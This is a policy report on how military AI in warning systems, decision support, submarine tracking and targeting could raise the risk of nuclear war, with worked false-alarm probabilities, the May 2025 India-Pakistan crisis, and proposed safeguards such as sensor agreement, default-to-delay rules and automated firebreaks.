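# Design safeguards or new treaties: reducing the risk that military AI leads to nuclear war

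## What are the two approaches, and what are they meant to make safe?

Nuclear-armed states are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to the systems they use to detect attacks, sort intelligence, pick targets and draw up plans. Some of these uses could make nuclear war more likely, for instance by giving a leader a false picture of an attack, or by convincing a rival that the rival's weapons would not survive a first strike. Specialists disagree about the remedy. One school wants each state to build safeguards into its own systems and institutions. A state can do that at once and without anyone's permission, whereas treaties take years, are hard to verify and have often collapsed. The other school doubts that such safeguards will last. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) warns that fear of being left behind may push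 a state to automate more of its nuclear forces. In the second school's view, only an agreement that also binds the state's rival can relieve that pressure.

Both approaches aim to make nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) safe. NC3 consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit orders. American NC3 includes about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office expects maintaining and modernising them to cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034.

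Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the standard for this system as "always/never". It must always be able to carry out a president's order to launch, and it must never allow a launch or detonation by accident or without that order. These demands conflict, so most safeguards in this debate reduce readiness somewhat. For example, a lock that takes an extra minute to open helps prevent an unauthorized launch but also delays an authorized one.

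### From sensor to launch order

The American launch procedure is the best documented. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs it minute by minute for a Russian missile attack. The timeline is unofficial, and a real crisis might not follow it, but it gives a fair idea of the sequence.

Infrared satellites detect the hot plume of a rising missile about a minute after launch. Ground radars, at sites that include Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom, detect the missile in mid-flight, 10 to 15 minutes after launch. The United States looks for agreement between the two, a rule called "dual phenomenology". Infrared and radar rest on different physical principles, so a single fault is unlikely to cause a false reading in both. That protection holds only while the two sources stay independent, so using one piece of software to merge their data could weaken it.

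The data go to warning centres, mainly those of NORAD (the joint US-Canadian air defence command) and Strategic Command (STRATCOM, which runs American nuclear forces). By minute 4, the crews there must report no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. In Blair's sequence, they report this before the radars have detected anything.

Medium or high confidence triggers a conference of commanders. Officers notify the president and dial in whichever advisers they can reach. At around minute 9, the head of STRATCOM briefs the president on the threat, the possible responses and the deaths each would cause. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join in time, and that those who do only listen unless the president asks for their views. A mistaken reading can trigger such a conference. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook an object in space for a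 submarine-launched missile, and commanders convened a threat assessment conference as a result, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*.

The president alone then makes the decision. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule it, as the Congressional Research Service explains in a separate paper on launch authority. The president chooses from prepared plans, which an aide carries in a case, and confirms their identity with codes from a personal card. The Pentagon's war room turns the choice into a message about half the length of a tweet, with the launch time, the codes that unlock the weapons and others that prove the order is genuine. Missile, submarine and bomber crews receive it by about minute 20. Missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, and the first Russian warheads land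 between minutes 27 and 30.

Other states assign authority over nuclear weapons differently. In China it rests with the Central Military Commission, whose orders in a nuclear campaign would probably go straight to the launch units and bypass the joint commands, according to sources reviewed in Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026). India gives the decision to a political council under the prime minister. A safeguard designed around the US president's role in ordering a launch may therefore have no obvious counterpart elsewhere.

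### How many minutes a leader has

A land-based missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast might take half that. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate a president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the warning, review the options and decide, once the time for mechanical steps is subtracted. Blair's timeline allows about seven minutes, from minute 10 to minute 17.

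A missile launched from a submarine leaves even less time. In Blair's sequence, the briefing ends at about minute 10, and the first silo missiles launch about five minutes after the president gives the order. If a warhead is due at minute 15, those steps take up the whole flight and leave the president no time to think. This may be why a study of presidential decision time by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) identifies an attack aimed at the national leadership as the most worrying case.

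Missile flight times are fixed, but the deadline is partly a choice, because it binds only a president who wants to fire the silo missiles before they are lost. A posture that keeps this option open is called launch under attack. It allows a state to fire its missiles after warning of an attack and before the attacking warheads land. The silo missiles Blair describes, which leave minutes before the first Russian detonations, are an example. A president could also wait, since bombers can take off early in a crisis and submarines might well survive the attack and fire later. Critics of launch under attack point to the several false warnings that the United States received during the Cold War. Its defenders reply that presidents already have the option to wait and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack. Whichever side is right, a state can change this posture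 by itself.

Waiting makes sense only for a state with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. The standard example is a missile submarine that no enemy can find. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) counts AI that could reliably locate submarines or mobile missile launchers among the most destabilising prospects, because a state that doubts it could retaliate has more reason to fire first.

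### Three terms from the debate about AI

A decision-support system is software that gathers and interprets information or suggests options but leaves the formal decision to a person. An example is a program that merges satellite and radar data into one assessment for a warning officer. Most of the debate about AI and nuclear weapons concerns such software, since hardly anyone proposes letting a machine order a launch.

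Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. For example, an officer who sees a high-confidence warning on the screen might explain away the fact that radar has detected nothing. According to Shanahan, time pressure and extreme stress make this bias worse. Officers face plenty of both during a nuclear alert.

Entanglement means that nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, networks, bases or missiles, so an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. For example, the American AEHF communications satellites serve both, and an enemy who disabled them to win a conventional battle might appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.

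### What is known about AI in nuclear forces today

In September 2025 Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 or its formal decision procedures, though he thought AI was almost certain to spread through neighbouring systems. Eight months later, Yuan (2026) wrote in *China and AI-Military Integration* of nuclear-armed states that were already integrating AI into NC3. They probably disagree partly because they define NC3 differently. Software that predicts when a radio terminal will fail, for example, could be considered either part of NC3 or a separate maintenance tool. But Shanahan's judgment is also hard to reconcile with what General Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM, told Congress in March 2025. Cotton said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and spoke of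 opportunities to bring it into the architecture of nuclear systems, while promising to keep a human "in the loop" for any decision on nuclear use.

American early warning already relies on semi-automated tools that detect and track launches, and human operators interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two projects that would go further. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile, in order to reduce false tracks. The second project, reported in September 2026, is the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit's planned technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Outside early warning, Saalman finds signs of AI in diagnostics for NC3 equipment,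 maintenance of the B-52 bomber and management of the warhead stockpile. None of these uses gives a machine the authority to launch, but the warning projects are close to the first steps of Blair's timeline, where there is the least time to discover a mistake.

For China, Saalman relies largely on technical, media and industry reports, because official papers contain principles but few specifics. Those reports link AI to missile guidance, radars and early-warning platforms, and bombers. Yuan adds that the Chinese military is working on decision-support systems, and cites a study reporting that China has placed sensors in the oceans and in space with the eventual goal of tracking American submarines worldwide. If that tracking succeeded, it would affect the nuclear balance without involving any country's NC3.

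Russia is the hardest of the three to describe because little public detail exists about which of its warning or command systems use AI now. The Soviet early-warning network was already partly automated when it raised a false alarm in 1983.

Secrecy limits what anyone can say about all three. Even the relatively open United States published no nuclear posture review in 2025. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* (2026) explains that the US instruction on missile warning became public only through a freedom-of-information request, with passages blacked out. A legible passage shows that warning doctrine for regional theatres accepts possible false alarms in exchange for earlier alerts. Outsiders need to know about such trade-offs to understand how an AI tool would behave in the system, but they usually can't find out.

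### Design measures and agreements

A design measure is a safeguard that a state builds into its own systems or institutions without needing another state's consent. It may be a technical safeguard in hardware or software, such as a lock, an isolated network, or a rule that slows the system down when data conflict. The unlock codes in an American launch order are one example, because crews cannot enable their missiles without them. A design measure may also be institutional, working through law, procedure, training, force posture or independent review. In its defence act for 2022, Congress ordered an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning system. A decision to give up launch under attack would be a far more consequential institutional safeguard.

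Agreements also vary in strength. A treaty binds states under international law, as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty did when it restricted American and Soviet ground-launched missiles. A political commitment is a public pledge that is not legally binding, such as the statement on human control over nuclear use that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in November 2024. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or advance notice of missile tests, reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The United States has proposed launch notifications among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, but by May 2026 the idea had "not yet gained consensus", according to the State Department, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*.

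Some measures fit more than one of these categories. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) lists the American-led Political Declaration on military AI, endorsed by about sixty countries, as a confidence-building measure, though it seems closer to a political commitment. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that leaders who cannot agree on a joint statement could each declare that they will not use AI in launch decisions. Such a declaration is a political commitment to the outside world, and also an institutional safeguard if the armed forces write it into their procedures.

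The two approaches are hardest to tell apart when states agree on a design. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes technical talks among the nuclear powers on automated "firebreaks", barriers inside command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Supporters of either approach could claim the proposal, because states would be agreeing to install a technical safeguard.

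### Three versions of the claim that design is better

People who prefer design to treaties may hold any of three positions, and the sections that follow test all of them.

The boldest claim is that treaties add nothing. On this view, how dangerous a state is depends only on the quality of its safeguards, not on what it has signed. A single serious danger that arises from a rival's conduct, and that no domestic safeguard can address, would refute this. The hunt for submarines is an obvious candidate, because a navy can make its own submarines quieter but cannot by itself stop another navy from looking for them.

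A more moderate position is that design should come first and treaties later. On this view, agreements have value, but states should adopt the safeguards they can now and negotiate once they understand the technology. Waiting does little harm if rivals become more willing to accept limits as their own safeguards mature. But if they build their forces around fast AI tools and come to depend on them, the chance of a treaty may be gone by the time anyone is ready to write one.

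The remaining position is that agreements are useful mainly when they specify designs. Su and colleagues point out that states broadly endorse human control, the principle that people and not machines decide on nuclear use, but have yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight. An article in War on the Rocks goes further, arguing that ruling out an AI that seizes control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the real risks of unintended launch. On this view, a promise of human control is worth little until it specifies what the person must be able to see, and for how long. Agreements that lower the risk without covering software, as a hotline or a cap on missile numbers might, would be evidence against this position.

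The view that treaties add nothing contradicts both of the milder positions. Those two are compatible, since a state could start with its own safeguards and later negotiate for its rivals to adopt the ones that worked.

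## How could military AI lead to the use of nuclear weapons?

Sceptics think the best-known fear, that a machine will launch nuclear weapons by itself, is very unlikely to come true. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives their reasons. Political leaders trust their own judgment and would not hand over the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power. American law calls for a human in the loop. Armed forces also have little need for AI for this. They want it for conventional campaigns, in which they must find moving targets and strike repeatedly, whereas nuclear plans mostly cover large targets chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found no projects on nuclear decisions.

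The sceptics are probably right that leaders won't delegate launch decisions to AI. But a president who keeps sole authority can still act on a false report, or launch early for fear of losing the missiles to an attack. AI could contribute to either mistake without controlling a weapon.

Researchers usually classify escalation by intent. It is deliberate when a state means to intensify a conflict, and inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but crosses a line without realising how much it matters to its rival. Accidental escalation starts with an unplanned event, such as a malfunction. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, cites India's accidental launch of a BrahMos cruise missile in 2022 as a warning of how this could begin. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that AI could contribute to all three kinds but focuses on inadvertent escalation,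 because it can occur even when the software works as intended.

### A false or overconfident warning

Suppose a program that merges satellite and radar data mistakes a harmless object for a missile, or reports high confidence based on weak evidence. The warning crew has a minute or two and no way to check how the program reached its result, so the crew passes the assessment on. The leader hears that warheads will land within 20 minutes and that the silo missiles may be lost if the country waits, and orders a launch before anyone finds the error.

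Developers have almost no data from real nuclear crises, so they would have to train such a program largely on simulations. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) warns that a program trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks may learn patterns that mean little in practice, and then mistake a conventional strike for the prelude to a nuclear one. A hostile state could also tamper with the training data. But Chatham House suggests that faster and fuller analysis of sensor data might give leaders more time to decide.

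Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. As an illustration, suppose the chance of a real attack in any peacetime hour is 1 in 10 million. The system detects 99.9% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 an hour, or about one false alarm every 11 years. A billion such hours would contain about 100 attacks, nearly all of them detected, and about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms would be real.

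In a crisis, a leader might put the chance of attack at 1 in 10,000 an hour. A billion hours would then contain about 100,000 attacks and still only about 10,000 false alarms, so the same alarm looks about 91% likely to be real. In general, if *p* is the chance of an attack in that hour, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives:

Chance that an alarm is real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

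| Situation (illustrative) | Chance of attack in the hour | False-alarm rate per hour | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | about 1% |
| Peacetime, with a tenth of the false alarms | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | about 9% |
| Crisis | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 91% |
| Crisis, with ten times the false alarms | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 50% |

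False alarms are most dangerous in a crisis because people have the least reason to doubt them. In peacetime an officer can dismiss an alarm as implausible, much as a Soviet officer did in 1983. In the crisis example that doubt is hard to justify, although one alarm in eleven is still false. The leader's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack is also a guess. If the rival has no intention of attacking and the true chance is still 1 in 10 million, the leader will think the alarm is 91% likely to be real when the correct figure is 1%. Crises also put more aircraft, drones and conventional missiles in the sky, which may make false alarms more frequent. With ten times as many false alarms, an alarm would be real only half the time even if the leader's estimate were right, but a leader who did not know about the increase would still assume 91%.

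By the same arithmetic, adding an independent sensor would make alarms much more reliable. Suppose the alarm sounds only when a second sensor, with the same error rates, also detects an attack. If the sensors' errors are unrelated, both would falsely detect an attack in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, and even a peacetime alarm would be real about 99.9% of the time. But if one program processes both feeds, a single flaw could make both report a false attack, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In the worst case, only about 1% of peacetime alarms would be real, as with a single sensor, but the crew would still believe it had two separate confirmations.

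The state that runs the warning system controls most of these causes, since it chooses the software, the sensors and the launch posture. A rival can increase the risk by corrupting data or raising tension, but the country that would suffer the mistaken strike has almost no control over these causes. For example, a flaw in Russia's warning software could endanger the United States even if the American software worked perfectly.

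### Advice that narrows the options or hurries the leader

AI can also mislead a leader even when there is no false warning. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, divides military decision-support systems into those that describe a situation, those that predict what will happen and those that recommend a response. A description can push a commander towards escalation through its layout or wording alone. Prediction works well for physical events, such as where a missile will land, but poorly for a rival's intentions, which matter most in a nuclear crisis. A recommendation can leave out the option of waiting, or present it as the riskiest choice.

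A program might classify a rival's troop movements as preparation for an attack and offer a commander three military responses. The commander picks the mildest. The rival, using similar software, treats that response as confirmation of hostile intent and responds within the hour. Each side now expects the other to move fast, so neither wants to wait for diplomacy. People have made every decision, but with less time and fewer options than they would have had without the software.

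Human operators do not reliably catch a machine's mistakes under pressure. Chatham House cites the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 while human operators were overseeing it. Experiments in which language models play national leaders have added to the concern, though real leaders might use a model's advice quite differently.

How much harm hurried advice could do depends on a country's nuclear posture. Russia and the United States can launch nuclear weapons within minutes. According to SIPRI, China and India typically store their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. This leaves more time to discover an error.

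A state can slow down its own decision-support software, but it cannot control how fast a rival acts. AI Frontiers gives the example of boost-glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences and could, by its estimate, cut the time for a decision to under ten minutes. That estimate may overstate the lost time for a state with infrared satellites, which would still detect the launch. The greater effect would be that radar confirmed the attack later or not at all.

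### Tracking submarines and mobile missiles

A state with a secure second-strike capability can wait to find out whether an ambiguous warning is real. If AI helps a rival find its submarines or mobile launchers, the state may no longer feel safe waiting. In a crisis, it might then disperse its missiles, prepare to launch on warning, or strike first before its weapons are destroyed. The rival would detect some of these preparations and could easily mistake them for the start of an attack.

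The threat to submarines seems further off than the threat to mobile launchers on land. Analysts have suggested that a navy could place swarms of underwater drones in the passages that submarines use, but the Arms Control Association judged in 2024 that the necessary sensors, such as laser and magnetic detectors, were still immature. On land, reconnaissance drones could watch mobile launchers while software combines radar, satellite and electronic signals to learn their routines. If one power demonstrated this ability in an exercise or a regional war, others might respond by putting more warheads on missiles they can launch on warning. They would then depend more heavily on their warning systems, which have the problems described above.

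SIPRI expects large and varied nuclear arsenals to stay fairly secure in the near term, while smaller forces such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable. It also thinks China's concern about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for its nuclear build-up.

Fear of a rival's tracking software can have effects even if the software does not work. Intelligence agencies can count ships and missiles, but they have no comparable way to measure a rival's algorithms. AI Frontiers cites the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans believed in Soviet advantages that did not exist. A government could similarly overestimate its rival's tracking software.

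The rival controls the military AI that creates this threat, but the threatened state can make its launchers harder to find by adding decoys or moving the launchers more often. The threatened state also decides how to respond, and switching to launch on warning would make a mistaken launch more likely.

### Conventional strikes on nuclear forces

A conventional attack on entangled forces can cause similar fear. For example, planning software might propose a list of radars and command posts whose loss would cripple an enemy's air defences, but one of the command posts also handles nuclear orders. Human planners would normally look for such dangers, but incomplete data may hide the connection, or the software may give it too little weight. If the strike succeeds, the enemy may conclude that an attempt to disarm it has begun.

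The Arms Control Association considers the risk greatest when both the planning software and the weapons are partly autonomous, because it may be unclear who is responsible for checking what a strike could provoke. An accident could provoke the same response as a deliberate strike, for example if a drone malfunctioned and damaged a missile launcher, or if the defenders mistook a reconnaissance drone for an armed one.

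Ukraine has already used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar, according to SIPRI. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that might lead it to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not used them, which suggests that damage to nuclear-related forces does not by itself provoke a nuclear response. But Russia has a large arsenal, and the attacks came nowhere near destroying its ability to retaliate. A country with a smaller arsenal might react differently.

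Both the attacker and the defender affect whether an attack hits nuclear forces. The attacker picks the targets and decides how far to trust its software, and the defender decides whether its nuclear and conventional forces share bases and networks. Separating them makes an accidental attack on the nuclear forces less likely but does not prevent a deliberate one.

### Fabricated media

Generative AI makes it cheap to produce a convincing video of a general announcing a nuclear alert or a president admitting defeat. A leader might believe it, but it is more likely that the public and the press would believe it first and demand a response while officials spent hours checking whether it was genuine. A fake can also raise a leader's estimate of how likely an attack is. In the example above, a higher estimate raised the probability that an alarm was real from 1% to 91%.

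Fake statements or footage may come from a rival government, but they could equally come from a partisan with a laptop in either country or a third one. Governments cannot stop all of these sources, but they can set up ways to authenticate their own statements, train officials to distrust dramatic footage, and ask the rival government directly, provided that someone there answers.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

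The fighting between India and Pakistan from 7 to 10 May 2025 involved AI-assisted targeting, fabricated media and a strike near a nuclear headquarters. It began after gunmen killed 26 people in Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure. Missile, drone and artillery attacks continued until a ceasefire on 10 May. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) calls the conflict the most serious military crisis between the two countries in decades.

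The available information about AI targeting comes from the Indian Army. In October 2025 Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who had headed its information systems during the operation, told reporters that the army had fed 26 years of data on Pakistani forces into software. The software predicted where along the border a particular gun or missile unit would be. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* reports a claimed accuracy of 94%, and Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) quotes Sahni as saying "over 90 per cent". Neither article explains how the army measured this. Sahni said that humans remained in the loop throughout.

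Sahni's 94% figure describes how well the army's software located equipment, not how often strikes hit the wrong thing. Nazir and Imtiaz's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* nevertheless takes it to mean that about one strike in 17 could go wrong. These accounts also do not connect the software with the air force's attacks on Pakistani airbases, which are large, fixed sites that planners can find without AI.

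The fabricated media are better documented. On 8 May several Indian outlets, including the *Times of India*, reported that Pakistan's military spokesman had admitted the loss of two fighter jets. Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* showed that the video behind these reports was footage of a December 2024 press conference with a fake soundtrack, almost certainly AI-generated. The outlets later changed or removed their stories. An AI-generated picture of Rawalpindi's stadium in ruins drew millions of views, according to RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster. After the ceasefire, Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025) debunked a clip in which the American president appeared to accuse India of breaking it. Nazir and Imtiaz also describe fake audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert,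 but that claim lacks corroboration.

AI produced only some of the false material. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War Between India and Pakistan* (2025) found false reports of victories and doctored videos in mainstream news and on social media in both countries. The Economic Times' *Operation Social Media* reports that 179 of the 437 misleading posts the centre analysed came from verified accounts, but that count covers all kinds of false content, whether or not AI was used to make it. Indian and Pakistani experts told McClafferty that the volume of contradictory reports made it hard to know which sources to trust. There is no public evidence that a fake changed a military decision.

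India struck the Nur Khan airbase near Islamabad early on 10 May, in what was probably the most dangerous moment of the crisis. Satellite images confirm damage there. The base is in the same military district as the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear forces. The division's offices are over a kilometre away according to the Stimson Center, and just over a mile away according to a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that India did not intend to attack nuclear facilities, though one described the location as a message that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. McClafferty considers the strike the crisis's main risk of inadvertent escalation, because Pakistan could have read it as a signal that India was able to destroy its nuclear command.

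It remains unclear whether Pakistan did so. According to reports that morning, its prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use. The defence minister then denied that any meeting had taken place or was scheduled. Indian media reported intercepted messages in which Pakistanis worried about their command systems, but nobody outside the government can check them. There is very little evidence for a rumour that India also hit a suspected nuclear storage site at Kirana Hills, and the Indian Air Force denies it.

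The cause of American alarm is also disputed. The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, citing *The New York Times*, reports that officials became particularly concerned after the Nur Khan strike. But Vice President JD Vance had called the Indian prime minister hours before the strike to warn of a dramatic escalation, and the Stimson Center points out that whatever intelligence prompted his call must have come earlier still.

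### How much risk does AI add?

The May 2025 crisis gives the sceptics a good deal of support. McClafferty, who interviewed 30 experts and former officials from India and Pakistan, concludes that most of the escalation was deliberate. Officials spread some of the most consequential misinformation without using AI. Pakistan publicly denied sending drones into India on the night of 7 May, so when India retaliated the next morning, many Pakistanis saw it as fresh aggression. The accidental BrahMos launch of 2022 did not involve AI either, and false alarms and entangled forces date back to the Cold War.

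AI might also reduce some of these dangers. Zatsepina reviews proposals for using it to detect threats more reliably, train leaders in simulated crises and check compliance with arms-control agreements. She doubts that they would work without transparent software and trust between rivals, both of which are scarce. Nobody can yet say with confidence how much AI changes the probability of nuclear war, because research on AI and deterrence is, as Zatsepina acknowledges, largely conceptual and draws on war games, simulations and expert opinion.

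If humans are the main danger, AI still matters because it is changing what they know and how much time they have to decide. AI Frontiers argues that AI already makes a human decision for nuclear war more likely by fuelling arms races, causing miscalculation and speeding up weapons, but objects to how much attention and research money go to machines with launch authority. According to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said that they intend to keep humans in control of nuclear use. Even if all nine did so, a leader could still receive a false warning, or fear that a rival had found the country's submarines.

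## Which design measures are proposed, and how would they work?

Most safeguards that specialists now propose would either improve the warning that reaches a leader or give the leader more time to weigh it. They cost money or sacrifice speed or information, and several exist only in outline.

### Keeping AI out of launch functions

The simplest proposal bars AI from deciding to launch, confirming that a launch order is genuine, or sending the order to the crews. People would do these tasks with conventional software, in which a programmer has written every instruction and a colleague can check it. The ban would prevent a launch by machine and remove one way a faulty or hacked model could produce a false order. States would give up little by accepting it, because hardly anyone wants a machine that can launch nuclear weapons.

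Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin come closest to an exception, arguing in War on the Rocks that the United States needs its own version of the Soviet "Dead Hand" to deter an attack on Washington. Dead Hand monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and passed launch authority to a lower-level official if it could not reach the leadership. Lowther and McGiffin's worry is reasonable, but a command system that can survive a first strike would address it without automation. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recommends building one.

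A ban on AI in launch functions leaves open what AI may do in the steps before the order. For those steps, Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, suggests judging each use separately. A use is less risky if:

- mistakes have small consequences
- businesses already do something similar
- people have time to review the output
- there is a clear right answer to check it against
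- the rest of the system can run without it
- something independent of the AI can limit the damage when it fails

Predicting which missile part will wear out next meets most of these conditions, but merging warning data during an attack fails at least the first and the third. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* makes a similar distinction, treating early warning and decision support as the uses with the highest stakes.

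### Separate networks

Isolation means running nuclear command on its own computers and communication links, so that a fault or an intruder in a conventional system cannot reach it. A state can also reduce entanglement between its nuclear and conventional forces by giving each its own satellites, radars and bases.

Keeping nuclear and conventional systems separate would require a second set of expensive equipment and lose whatever the conventional sensors might have added. American policy is moving towards integration instead. Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, describes a Pentagon programme to join sensors on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace into one system, and quotes General Cotton praising closer "integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities".

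Disconnecting the networks would not stop every error from passing between them. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to Shanahan, and far more conventional sensors and intelligence tools feed into the nuclear enterprise or could. An analyst might read an AI-written summary on one network and type its conclusion into another that has no AI. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort, but it depends on analysts knowing where a summary came from.

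### Sensors that must agree

The United States looks for agreement between infrared satellites and radar, and this practice could become a strict requirement. The system would not report an attack with high confidence until two sensors that work on different principles and feed separate software had both detected it. Much of the benefit is lost if even a few of the same things can fool both sensors.

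For example, if each sensor has a 0.001 chance of giving a false alarm in some period and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both give one is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. But if 10% of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the other sensor, such as a single AI model that reads both feeds, the chance of a shared false alarm is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. The remaining failures coincide by chance less than once in a million periods (0.0009 × 0.0009), which hardly changes the total. A false alarm from both sensors is therefore about a hundred times as likely as a designer who assumed independence would have calculated.

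In general, if *q* is each sensor's chance of a false alarm and *b* is the share of false alarms with a common cause:

Chance that both sensors give a false alarm = *bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)²

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Two sensors both wrong | Three sensors all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 10,000 |
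| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The last column assumes that a shared cause fools all three sensors. A third sensor makes the system a thousand times more reliable if it fails independently of the other two, but barely improves it if 10% of failures are shared. In the second case, a state would gain far more from cutting that share to 1% than from buying another radar.

A common cause of failure can lie outside both the sensors and the model. In November 1979, a training tape in an operational American warning computer set off a false alarm. A realistic training tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so Lin thinks an AI merging those data would almost certainly have reported an attack. Finding the error required someone who could consider information outside those data.

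Requiring both sensors to agree also makes it easier to miss a real attack. If each sensor misses 1 in 1,000 attacks and their failures are unrelated, the combined system misses about 1 in 500. An enemy who knows the rule needs to blind only one sensor. Radar picks up a missile 10 to 15 minutes after launch, so waiting for radar confirmation can use up half the flight time of a land-based missile and all the flight time of one launched from a nearby submarine.

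### Default to delay

Warning software could also slow down automatically when it receives anomalous inputs, where a conventional design might trigger a faster alert. Nazir and Imtiaz call this "default-to-delay" and present it as a built-in version of what the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when he reported a malfunction instead of passing on an alarm about five American missiles.

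In a simple form of the rule, the software might hold its confidence level at medium if the satellites reported only a handful of launches, when planners would expect hundreds in a real first strike, and no other source supported the report. It would show the crew which readings conflict and send the raw data to a second centre that uses different software. The level could rise only when the conflict was resolved or a set time ran out. This addresses false or overconfident warnings. A similar pause in decision-support software would work against advice that hurries a leader.

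Critics object that a state known to hesitate may tempt an attacker. An enemy could jam or spoof sensors to create the anomalies that trigger the delay. A real first strike would also be anomalous, since no warning system has ever observed one. A workable rule would probably have to delay only when sensors disagree with each other, not when they agree on something unprecedented.

The delay weakens deterrence less when more of a country's nuclear forces would survive an attack. Three minutes is a large part of the seven that a president has in Blair's timeline, but a president with submarines at sea can lose those minutes and still retaliate. A country with a few dozen launchers at known sites may not have that assurance, so its generals have stronger reasons to reject the rule.

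### Automated firebreaks

The Arms Control Association wants nuclear powers to discuss firebreaks, which would stop an action, whereas default to delay only slows down an assessment. Nobody has yet published a detailed design for a firebreak. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, which calls existing recommendations "tentative and scattershot", describes a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The project aims to produce a menu of specific measures, test them in tabletop exercises for the American case, and then ask experts on other nuclear states whether they would work there.

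One plausible firebreak would screen for conventional strikes on nuclear forces. Before a target list from planning software reached the weapons, a separate program would compare it with a register of sites that may serve the enemy's nuclear forces, and block any match until a senior officer had reviewed it. The review would take time, and the target might be gone before it ended. The check would also depend on the intelligence behind the register. If nobody knows that a command post handles nuclear orders, the program won't block a strike on it.

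The barrier should probably be ordinary code outside the AI. Shanahan warns that enforcing what AI agents must not do will be much harder than directing them to particular tasks. An instruction inside the model can fail when the model fails, whereas a short conventional program that checks the output does not depend on the model's understanding.

### A numerical limit on accidental launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose that states set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, for example 1 in 10 million a year, and accept any combination of people, conventional software and AI that stays below it. Unlike all the measures so far, this one would not require a specific design feature.

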